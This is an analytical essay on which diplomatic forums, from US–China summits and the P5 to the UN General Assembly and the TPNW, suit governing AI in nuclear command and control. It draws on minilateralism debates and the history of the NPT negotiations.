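# Broad and narrow diplomatic forums for governing AI in nuclear weapons systems

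## Nuclear-related AI and the forums that discuss it

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are India, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Each of the nine has a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the people, sensors, computers and links it uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Artificial intelligence is entering parts of these systems and spreading through the ordinary military and intelligence systems around them. Governments have discussed limits on these uses of AI in settings ranging from a meeting of two presidents to a vote of the whole United Nations, and they disagree about which settings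 are suitable.

They disagree much less, at least in public, about the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons. Four of the P5 have made political statements to that effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists. Yet when Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on the subject in autumn 2025, none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea and Russia had voted no at the committee stage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions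 on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also opposed it.

The agreement on principle is limited. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position by October 2025 (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). The states that have taken one do not all mean the same thing by "human control".

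### From a warning to a launch order

Suppose a state is prepared to fire its missiles before incoming ones land, a posture called launch on warning. Satellites and radars pick up what looks like a missile launch. Computers combine the readings, and officers judge whether the attack is real. Intelligence staff add what they know about the adversary and the wider crisis. Advisers then present the leader with options that planners drew up long before. The leader decides, and the communications network carries the order to missile crews, submarines and bombers.

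In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, sets out the five functions of nuclear command and control in US doctrine: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out the order) and force management (training, deploying and maintaining the weapons). Shanahan notes that the whole sequence may take minutes under launch on warning, while leaders could deliberate for weeks in another kind of crisis.

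AI could enter at nearly every step. The United States already uses older, rule-based AI in early warning to merge data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated and expects newer AI to change how they process, verify and present information. In intelligence work, AI could combine satellite images, sensor data and reports from human sources. In planning, it could help to develop options, though it would need a great deal of reliable data on both sides' forces. In communications, it could check that a message comes from the right sender. It could also predict when equipment will fail, a use that almost nobody at the workshop thought dangerous. Participants saw higher risks in planning, targeting and support for the decision itself.

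The systems that are hardest to map lie outside NC3. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that far more conventional networks and sensors feed or could feed into them. Shanahan's examples include the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and large language models that staff use for mission analysis. An analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment, a second office might build on that assessment, and the result could reach a nuclear planner unlabelled. The leader at the end of the chain would then not know that AI had influenced the information they received.

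Specialists disagree about whether AI is already in NC3. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate it directly. Some months earlier, the workshop participants had assumed that parts of the US system already contained it. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way, without adequate safeguards. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AI. The workshop counted rule-based programs, whereas Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, use the term in this context mainly for systems that learn from large quantities of data. Anyone drafting a rule on "AI in NC3" would have to choose between these definitions, because the wider one covers software that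 armed forces have relied on for years.

### Risks and claimed benefits

A false alarm is the most familiar danger. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. An officer working with a more capable system might be slower to doubt it, because people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. Psychologists call this automation bias, and stress and haste make it worse. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that an AI system could misread space debris or a routine rocket launch as an attack. There have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data for training or testing such a system, and the people who have to act on its output may not be able to follow its reasoning. An adversary might also deliberately corrupt the data.

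Supporters claim that AI's main benefit is giving leaders more time to think by sorting sensor data faster. Several workshop participants found this plausible, but others feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. A possibly stronger objection is that states can give their leaders more time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine. The participants knew of no US guidance or metrics for comparing AI with these alternatives, and the claimed benefit remains unproven until someone makes that comparison.

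Other claimed benefits are easier to accept. Shanahan lists more consistent tracking of adversary forces, safer and more reliable warheads, and better tools for verifying arms control agreements, but concludes that the risks probably outweigh the benefits wherever AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, raise the more uncomfortable possibility that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. This would help almost no one except the state making the threat, but it might make a government hesitate to give up that use of AI.

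Some of the danger arises even without AI in NC3. If one state's AI can find another's mobile missile launchers or submarines, the second state may fear losing its means of retaliation and decide to launch sooner. Chinese military researchers worry about this. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation from November 2026, describes a review of more than 100 Chinese studies, with warnings that US advances could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Nobody has measured that figure, but fears of this kind shape how states deploy their weapons.

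In May 2025 India struck a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate more of its response.

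### Two meanings of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P3) had made a broader commitment in a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, promising human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

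In the example above, software could classify the radar track as an attack, rank the response options and route the order to the missile crews, while a president chooses the response. That arrangement would satisfy the Biden-Xi formula. It would probably fail the P3's, which would also require people to be involved in judging the warning and transmitting the order. Mennesson and Harjani stress this gap, and think it unrealistic to expect China and the United States to limit AI across NC3 even if both keep their pledge on the decision. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told The New York Times, in remarks reported by Al Bayan, that no state has handed the launch button to AI, but that AI systems now shape all the information used to decide whether to press it. "All" is probably too strong, since participants in the 2025 workshop considered much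 of the US system too old to run modern AI.

The wider formula also has a weakness in the word "critical". Su and colleagues found that no government had fully spelled out which actions the word covers. A state could endorse the P3's wording, privately decide that sorting sensor data is not critical, and automate the sorting.

Diplomats borrowed much of their vocabulary from the separate UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons. A system with a human "in the loop" waits for a person before it acts, while one with a human "on the loop" acts as a person watches and can intervene. Governments use even these terms loosely. The United States holds its nuclear forces to a stricter standard than its conventional ones. Its 2022 nuclear policy review requires a human in the loop for critical actions, while its directive on autonomous weapons calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment".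 A conventional system that provides information for a nuclear decision could easily fall under the looser rule.

Su and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, some officials from non-nuclear-weapon states have objected to the whole principle because a pledge of human control may seem to legitimise nuclear use so long as a human orders it. Their objection was one reason the nuclear sentence was removed from a declaration on military AI that the United States opened to other states in 2023. An earlier paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), gives the milder explanation that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed much more discussion.

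In its December 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly took note of both formulas and then demanded human control and oversight over NC3 systems, without the qualifier "critical". This went well beyond China's pledge, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It went much less far beyond France's, but France still voted no. The two meanings of human control therefore cannot explain the whole vote, and the choice of forum must also have played a part.

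### Who meets where, and how they decide

Until about 2023, governments discussed military AI mostly as a question of autonomous weapons. Since then, as SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes, they have taken up the wider subject in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They discuss nuclear weapons in an older set of forums, which overlaps with these but has quite different rules.

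| Forum | Members | How it decides | Do nuclear-armed states attend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state talks, such as US–China summits | Two governments | Both must agree | Yes, both |
| P5 process, regular meetings since 2009 | The five nuclear-weapon states | All five must agree | The P5 only |
| NPT review conference, about every five years | Nearly all states | Consensus, so one state can block | The P5 do; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
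| UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament | All 193 UN members | Majority vote; resolutions on disarmament do not bind states | Yes, all nine are members |
| REAIM summits | States that choose to take part, with companies and researchers | Each state decides whether to endorse a non-binding text | Some |
| UN informal exchange on military AI, June 2026 | UN members and non-governmental organisations | No binding decisions | Some; the United States did not |
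| Conferences of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | 75 parties, with other states as observers | The parties agree on a declaration | None |

No forum in the table includes all nine nuclear-armed states and can also bind them. A majority vote produces a text quickly, but the nuclear-armed states can vote against it and continue as before. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the Assembly adopted more than 60 texts from that committee on the same day as the one on NC3, so a single resolution does not stand out for long. A consensus rule gives every state a reason to attend, but it also lets any one of them block an outcome. The NPT review conference that ended in May 2026 failed to reach consensus, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

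Voluntary endorsement avoids the veto but lets any state stay out. More than 60 countries, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed the text of the 2024 REAIM summit, which repeats the P3's wording on human control. China attended but did not sign.

Attendance is a weak point of the larger meetings. Klare (2026) reported in Arms Control Today that the United States was absent when UN members held their first informal exchange on military AI in Geneva. In October 2026, the United States told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to debate superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the TPNW's first review conference, which closed in early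 December 2026 by calling on them to ensure human control.

The smallest forums have weakened too. New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and no binding limit on either arsenal has replaced it. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with inspections to check the count. The treaty had no rules on AI, but Pogled.info's Bulgarian article *САЩ, Русия и Китай подготвят съвместно ограничение за изкуствения интелект* points out that once a state can no longer send inspectors to count the other side's missiles, it has more reason to rely on algorithms to find them.

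## The arguments for small groups, for universal forums and for using both

New START had two parties, and the UN General Assembly has 193 members. Scholars of international organisation have argued for decades about whether small or large groups achieve more, mostly with trade and climate change in mind. The arguments about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are largely versions of theirs.

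Scholars call cooperation in small groups minilateralism. According to *The New “New Multilateralism”* (Patrick, 2015), the political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992, the year Kahler published *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularised it. Kahler defined it as government by great powers working together, as quoted in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015). Naím's *Minilateralism* (2009) instead proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem.

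*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) adopts John Ruggie's technical definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that set out proper conduct for a whole class of actions. One such principle would be that every nuclear-armed state keeps humans in control of its weapons. A promise between only the United States and China would not meet the definition, even if it used the same words, because it would leave out the seven other nuclear-armed states.

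### Small groups: capability, secrecy and numbers

A rule about NC3 would apply to at most nine states, because only nine have nuclear weapons. If a state without them, such as Costa Rica, endorses human control, nothing changes in any command centre. The United States and Russia alone hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of threats to human survival. Few international problems can be solved by so few states. For comparison, Naím thought that a climate deal needed about 20 countries, which together produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions.

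Some countries without nuclear weapons may also belong on the list. Canada helps to run the North American command that would warn of a missile attack, and Greenland, part of the Kingdom of Denmark, hosts an American early-warning radar. Both Canada and Denmark could therefore have a part in applying a rule on AI in early warning. Naím's number for nuclear proliferation was 21, enough for the nuclear-armed states and "several other powers who care about them". With nine nuclear-armed states, that leaves 12 seats for countries without the weapons.

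The second argument is about bargaining. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each state can deal with *n* − 1 others and multiplying that by *n* counts each pair twice. Five states therefore make 10 pairs. The table also shows the chance of consensus, assuming that each state has a 95% chance of accepting a given draft, whatever the others do.

| Group | States | Pairs | Chance that all accept |
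|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state talks | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| The P5 | 5 | 10 | 77% |
| All nuclear-armed states | 9 | 36 | 63% |
| Naím's group for proliferation | 21 | 210 | 34% |
| UN members | 193 | 18,528 | 0.005% |

The count of 18,528 pairs greatly exaggerates the work in a large forum. Before a UN vote, one government drafts the text, others co-sponsor it, and regional groups and alliances settle much of the rest among themselves. The last column also overstates the problem, since allies tend to accept or reject a text together, and it applies only where every state has a veto. Under majority voting, the same 193 states would almost certainly adopt the draft.

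Changing the assumed 95% affects the result more than changing the number of states. If each of the P5 had only an even chance of accepting a draft, all five would accept it about 3% of the time, which is far worse than the odds for 21 fairly willing states. Falkner makes this objection to climate clubs, arguing that great powers that resist a costly policy in a large forum will usually resist it in a smaller one, because the size of the forum does not change what they want.

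The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 illustrates the arguments for and against small groups. Two weeks of negotiation among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then met informally and agreed on a short political text. Advocates of small groups often cite this episode, but Falkner notes that the leaders succeeded because they sidestepped the hardest issues, above all who would bear the cost of cutting emissions. The Biden–Xi statement similarly leaves out early warning and planning, where automation is more tempting.

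The third argument for small groups is secrecy, and it is weaker than it first seems. Patil and Rawat's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) notes that states hide how far they have brought AI into their forces because they want to keep an advantage over their adversaries. They might tell four other governments things that they would never tell 192. But an American official mainly needs to hide the flaws of US early-warning software from Russia and China, not from countries like Ireland, and any small group worth having would include Russia and China.

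*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including its failures. Sharing information about the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. Software that sorts satellite and radar data is surely complex. A small group reduces the risk of leaks to outsiders, but its members still risk exposing secrets to each other. The secrecy argument for small groups is therefore strongest for allies such as the P3 and weakest for the rivals most likely to misread each other's missiles.

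### Starting small and admitting others

Most advocates of small groups do not want them to stay small. Naím thought that any country willing to follow the founders' rules should be able to join later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to have, and suggest that the founders' interests explain this.

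In a toy example, five states want rules of strictness 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 on a ten-point scale, and any group settles on the preference of its middle member. If all five negotiate together, they get a 5. The three that want the strictest rules can get an 8 by starting alone, and can then require new members to accept that rule. They have to be careful about when they admit others, because a state that joins without really changing its mind may vote to loosen the rule.

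The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the standard example of a small group that succeeded and grew. It had 23 founding members in the 1940s, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 161 members by April 2015. Patrick gives an example closer to nuclear weapons, the Proliferation Security Initiative. The United States and a handful of like-minded countries set it up in 2003 to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction, and opened it to any state that would endorse their norms.

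NC3 fits this model badly. Naím would start with the countries that can act, and Downs and colleagues with those that want the deepest cooperation. In early trade talks these were largely the same countries, but most of the states that want strict rules on NC3 have no nuclear weapons. The P3 come closest to being both willing and able, since they have promised human control over more than the launch decision. A P3 club could probably agree on a fairly strict standard, but it would leave out Russia and China, so it would do little to reduce the danger that one of the allies and a rival misread each other. Falkner describes the same trade-off for climate clubs, where excluding reluctant powers makes an agreement easier to reach but less effective.

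It is also unclear why a reluctant state would join later. GATT members gave one another lower tariffs and access to a system for settling disputes, which outsiders did not get. But if an NC3 club lowered the risk of accidental nuclear war, states outside it would benefit too. Its members would have to offer newcomers something extra, perhaps help with testing software or a place on a crisis hotline. These are useful, but it is hard to imagine a government opening its command system to outside rules to get them.

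Small groups can also be too small, because two governments can settle a matter between themselves only if neither is worried about a third. India plans its forces with both China and Pakistan in mind, and China plans with the United States in mind. The limits Pakistan would accept might therefore depend on what India does, which depends partly on China and, in turn, on the United States.

Patrick found little concrete evidence that informal groups achieve more than formal organisations. That judgement is more than ten years old, but it should lower confidence that a small forum is obviously the practical choice. Patrick also lists drawbacks of relying on such groups, including less accountability and weaker universal institutions. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a law blog's reply to Naím, argues that the debate almost entirely ignored norms and legality. Naím had conceded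 that excluded countries would call the method undemocratic, but he thought ending the deadlock justified leaving them out. Exclusion is harder to accept for nuclear weapons than for tariffs, because a nuclear war could cause starvation in the excluded countries.

### Universal forums: who would suffer

How many people would starve after a nuclear war is contested. The best-known estimate, reported in *Extinction of the human species*, is that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, so temperatures would fall and crops would fail, including in countries that were not bombed.

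The estimate comes from combined climate, crop and fishery models, run for wars of several sizes. In the smallest war, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would kill 27 million people directly and leave 255 million without food by the end of the second year. In the largest, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons would kill 360 million directly and leave 5.3 billion without food. That scenario includes attacks on seven countries: China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Even if everyone in those countries went without food, around 3 billion of the people starving would live elsewhere.

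In one of the India–Pakistan war scenarios, cooling alone would reduce the calorie supply by less than 10% in India and Pakistan, which lie closer to the equator, but by between 30% and 86% in the nuclear-armed states further north, including the United States, Russia and China. This matters for the argument because the great powers, like other bystanders, would be harmed by a war they were not fighting.

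These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that international food trade stops completely and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Reaching 2 billion deaths also requires India and Pakistan to use at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, a yield more than twice the largest that either country has claimed for a test. The most important assumption is that the soot rises high enough to stay up. *Extinction of the human species* cites a rival team that expects fires to produce and spread less soot, with milder effects.

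Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the US laboratories that design nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of self-interest but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. Both camps largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

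*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, does not settle the matter. It traces the effects of a nuclear war from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and weather to harvests and markets, and concludes that uncertainty accumulates at each step. The largest war it proposes for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number used to produce the 5 billion figure.

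The case for a universal forum would hold even if the estimate of 5 billion deaths were ten times too high, because 500 million people would still starve, many of them in countries with no say in how anyone's warning system works. Radioactive fallout, which the committee did not study, also crosses borders. As Ross notes, the prospect of worldwide harm was an important reason for the states that negotiated the TPNW. The same reasoning applies to a false alarm that AI helps to cause.

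Being a likely victim gives a state a good claim to a hearing, but no knowledge of command systems or means of changing them. A defender of small groups could rightly add that the nuclear-armed states have every reason to prevent an accidental war, since their own people would be the first to die. But these states and the allies they protect also expect something in return for the risk, which is the protection they believe nuclear weapons provide. A country such as Costa Rica shares the risk without wanting the protection, so it would probably strike a different balance between a fast response and a safe one.

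### The NPT bargain and the open agenda

States that kept their promise under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons can also reasonably ask how the P5 are managing theirs. In return for that promise, the treaty protects their access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties, including the P5, to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The P5 still have their arsenals more than half a century later.

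According to Patil and Rawat, states that favour disarmament argue that nobody can verify how much AI the nuclear-armed states have put into their systems, and that this uncertainty adds to mutual fear. They also think the uncertainty complicates promises by nuclear-armed states to assist a country attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. They have asked for new confidence-building measures that deal directly with AI.

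The P5 can reasonably reply that the NPT does not mention command systems. Its disarmament article obliges them to negotiate about the weapons, not the software in radar stations. The NPT bargain therefore gives non-nuclear states a stronger political claim to be informed and heard than legal claim to set the rules. The political claim is weaker against the nuclear-armed states that never joined the treaty.

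The most practical advantage of a universal forum is its open agenda. Any UN member can propose a resolution in the General Assembly, and no state can veto it. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand used this freedom to propose a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, China voted in favour, and most other nuclear-armed states abstained. France and the United Kingdom reportedly lobbied NATO members to vote no, without success. In the P5 process, any of the three objectors could have stopped the proposal. The United Nations now has a panel of 21 scientists, which is due to report in 2027. Its work will be the UN's first broad study of the subject since 1988.

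The panel, however, needed only money and scientists, which the General Assembly could supply, while a rule on AI in early warning needs the cooperation of the governments that voted no. A large majority can adopt the rule, count it as a success and propose it again the next year without anyone applying it. Voting can even make agreement harder, because a government that has publicly explained its opposition to a text has a position to defend when the same idea comes up later in private talks.

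Kahler's history points to a different reason for keeping forums open. After 1945, the United States opposed bilateral and discriminatory deals because its policymakers believed they gave the powerful more leverage over the weak and made conflict more likely. The institutions they built still set conditions for membership, but ones that poorer and weaker countries could hope to meet. Nuclear diplomacy has never fully worked this way. A forum limited to states with nuclear weapons comes close to making possession a condition of entry, which nobody wants.

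### Dividing the work

Some writers would use both kinds of forum, with many states setting expectations and a few settling the details. The General Assembly could ask all nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of warning, decision and transmission, and to publish their policies for doing so. Russia and the United States, or the P5, could then work out matters that 193 governments cannot sensibly negotiate, such as how to test a warning system or when to tell each other about a serious malfunction.

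Falkner describes a formal way to combine small and universal forums for climate change. The great powers would get a recognised small forum linked to the universal treaty process. In return, they would accept special responsibilities, and weaker states would need some representation in the small forum. Falkner expects such an arrangement to help with dialogue and legitimacy but not to remove the basic conflicts of interest. An equivalent for NC3 might require the P5 to report on their AI talks to each NPT review conference and to answer questions.

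A looser version is called a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge. Robert Keohane and David Victor, whom Falkner cites, recommended building several clubs within such a complex instead of waiting for a single comprehensive climate regime. Work can then continue in one institution when it stops in another. The forums that discuss NC3 already form something like a regime complex, although nobody designed it.

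Overlapping forums also create problems. Patrick warns of forum-shopping, in which governments take each issue to whichever body suits them. A nuclear-armed state could tell the General Assembly that NC3 belongs in the P5 process, knowing that the P5 are not discussing it. Forums may also adopt different wording, and a government can then quote the weakest version. Governments can already do this with the two meanings of human control. Small foreign ministries suffer most from overlap because they cannot send experts to every meeting. Natorski finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance, despite the many initiatives.

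### Who should go first

People who accept a division of labour still disagree about whether small groups or universal forums should go first. Naím says a small group should, because its agreement gives everyone else something solid to build on. Nuclear history offers some support for this. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, a General Assembly vote is premature until the main powers agree.

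The opposite view is that small groups of states seldom start talks that would restrict them. If they do write the first text, it will suit them, and everyone else will have to accept or reject it as written. They might, for instance, adopt the narrow meaning of human control and declare the problem solved. A broad forum that moves first can set a higher standard, and governments that fall short then have to explain why.

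Starting with a small group makes sense when the nuclear-armed states already share an interest in a particular rule, because a few of them can write it down quickly and invite others to join. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, for example, already accept that humans should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They have no common position on AI in early warning, and reaching one could take a long time. Until they do, a small group has no rule to write down. It may be better to start that discussion in a broad forum, which may be the only place where states keep discussing the subject.

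### How to tell whether one forum influenced another

Diplomatic records offer some evidence on these arguments, and wording is the easiest part to trace. If a distinctive phrase first appears in one forum and later in another, someone brought it there. "Human control" is too common to prove anything, but the P3's longer formula is easy to trace. Copying is still weak evidence of persuasion, because the same three governments can repeat their wording in several forums without convincing anyone new.

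New commitments count for more, such as a nuclear-armed state making a promise for the first time or extending one from the launch decision to early warning. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have the most scope to make new commitments. The date of a commitment matters, and so does any sign that officials were responding to the other forum, such as a reference to it in a speech or explanation of vote.

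Breakdowns in talks between the great powers also test the argument for universal forums, whose supporters expect discussion to continue elsewhere. If it stops everywhere at once, they are wrong that universal forums keep the subject on the agenda. If other states keep discussing it but the great powers never take up the results, keeping it on the agenda has achieved little.

The hardest question is whether a forum changes what governments do. They might revise a doctrine, write a rule for buying software, set up a hotline or take an AI tool out of a warning centre. Most of this is secret, so outsiders rely largely on published policies, which may not match practice. They also have to check whether a change came before the agreement that might explain it. The American human-in-the-loop rule of 2022, for example, came before both the Biden–Xi statement and the General Assembly's vote, so neither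 could have caused it.

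## How small and large forums made earlier nuclear agreements

Governments have released drafts, telegrams and internal histories from much of the nuclear diplomacy of the 1960s and 1970s. These records show who raised an issue, who wrote the text and what other states changed. The NPT, the test-ban treaties of 1963 and 1996 and the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group each came out of a different mixture of small and large forums.

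### Ireland raises the spread of nuclear weapons

In September 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, told the General Assembly that states should stop the spread of nuclear weapons without waiting for disarmament. He soon proposed a trade in which the nuclear powers would not supply the weapons to other states, and those states would not make them. NATO members disliked the idea because the United States was considering ways to share nuclear weapons with its allies, as the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. Aiken withdrew his draft proposal and asked for a vote on one mild paragraph about the dangers of more nuclear-armed states. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 states abstained, including the Western-aligned countries.

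Ireland tried again every year. Critics at home complained that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers. In 1960 the Irish text won 68 votes, with 26 abstentions (UN General Assembly, voting record for *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, 1960).

The 1961 version of Ireland's resolution called for a binding international agreement, and nobody opposed it. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report by an Irish delegate, explains how Ireland managed this. Before the session, Irish diplomats gave copies of the draft to the American, British, French, Canadian, Japanese, Polish and Soviet governments. They moved a reference to inspection into the preamble to suit the Soviet Union and did not mention American weapons stationed in allied countries. France still could not vote for the text, so the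 Irish suggested that the committee adopt it by acclamation, which would spare France from recording an abstention. A Peruvian delegate agreed to propose this.

At the same session, Sweden proposed that the UN ask states on what conditions they would refuse to make nuclear weapons or to accept an ally's weapons on their territory. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and other NATO members voted against this in committee, and the Assembly then adopted it by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. Mexico's 2025 resolution on AI resembles the Swedish text more than the Irish one, since it passed comfortably over the objections of nuclear-armed states. But Ireland also had better luck, because both superpowers had already mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons in their own disarmament proposals that year. Aiken was therefore pressing them to do something they had begun to want.

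Aiken suggested that experts from the nuclear powers draft an agreement and that their governments sign it, after which the UN would approve it and all other states could join. He did not ask to take part in the drafting. This is roughly how the agreement was made, although it took almost seven years and the other states demanded changes.

### Two governments write the NPT

The talks moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union had set up in 1961 and co-chaired. It had five NATO members, five members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned states, including India, Mexico and Sweden. France never took its seat because President Charles de Gaulle considered the committee a propaganda exercise, according to the U.S. Department of State. Communist China was not a member.

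American and Soviet officials negotiated the central text privately, outside the committee, in the autumn of 1966, according to an internal history that staff of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) compiled around the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. The main obstacle was a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the treaty state only what it prohibited, not what it allowed. By December the two sides had tentatively agreed on the first two articles. In Article I, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear states acquire them. In Article II, the other states promise not to receive, make or seek help in making them.

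The United States had not shown its allies this wording, and West Germany reacted angrily. After months of talks, the United States gave its allies written interpretations, one of which allowed it to keep its own weapons in their countries. It passed these to the Soviet negotiator, who neither accepted nor rejected them. Both governments could accept the text because neither made the other say how it interpreted the silence. Governments today are similarly silent about what they mean by "human control".

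On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts that left the article on inspection blank. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* and the American history both record the changes that the other states then proposed.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament from the preamble into the articles | Mexico | Accepted in revised form |
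| Name nuclear disarmament explicitly in the disarmament article | Sweden | Accepted |
| Allow a review conference every five years if most parties ask for one | Sweden | Accepted |
| Let review conferences consider the aims in the preamble too | United Kingdom | Accepted |
| Give the treaty a fixed term, renewable by each party | Italy | Partly accepted: a conference after 25 years would decide on its future |
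| Allow all states to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful uses | Brazil, with India's support | Rejected |
| Commit the nuclear powers to specific steps towards disarmament | Romania | Rejected |
| Promise never to use nuclear weapons against states that renounce them | Romania | Rejected |

The American and Soviet co-chairmen refused to reopen Articles I and II. They made concessions mainly on the treaty's other promises, and some of these were important. The 1967 draft mentioned disarmament only as a declared intention in the preamble, but Article VI of the final treaty requires the parties to negotiate on it in good faith. This duty is weak because the article lists no steps and sets no timetable beyond ending the arms race at "an early date", but governments have been able to cite it ever since.

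Article IV also grew. The first version protected a right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to exchange information about it. The final version extends that exchange to equipment and materials, and requires states to help develop nuclear energy elsewhere if they can, with particular regard for poorer regions.

### What the large forum changed

The superpowers made these concessions because they needed other countries to sign. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have been of little use if the countries able to build them had stayed out.

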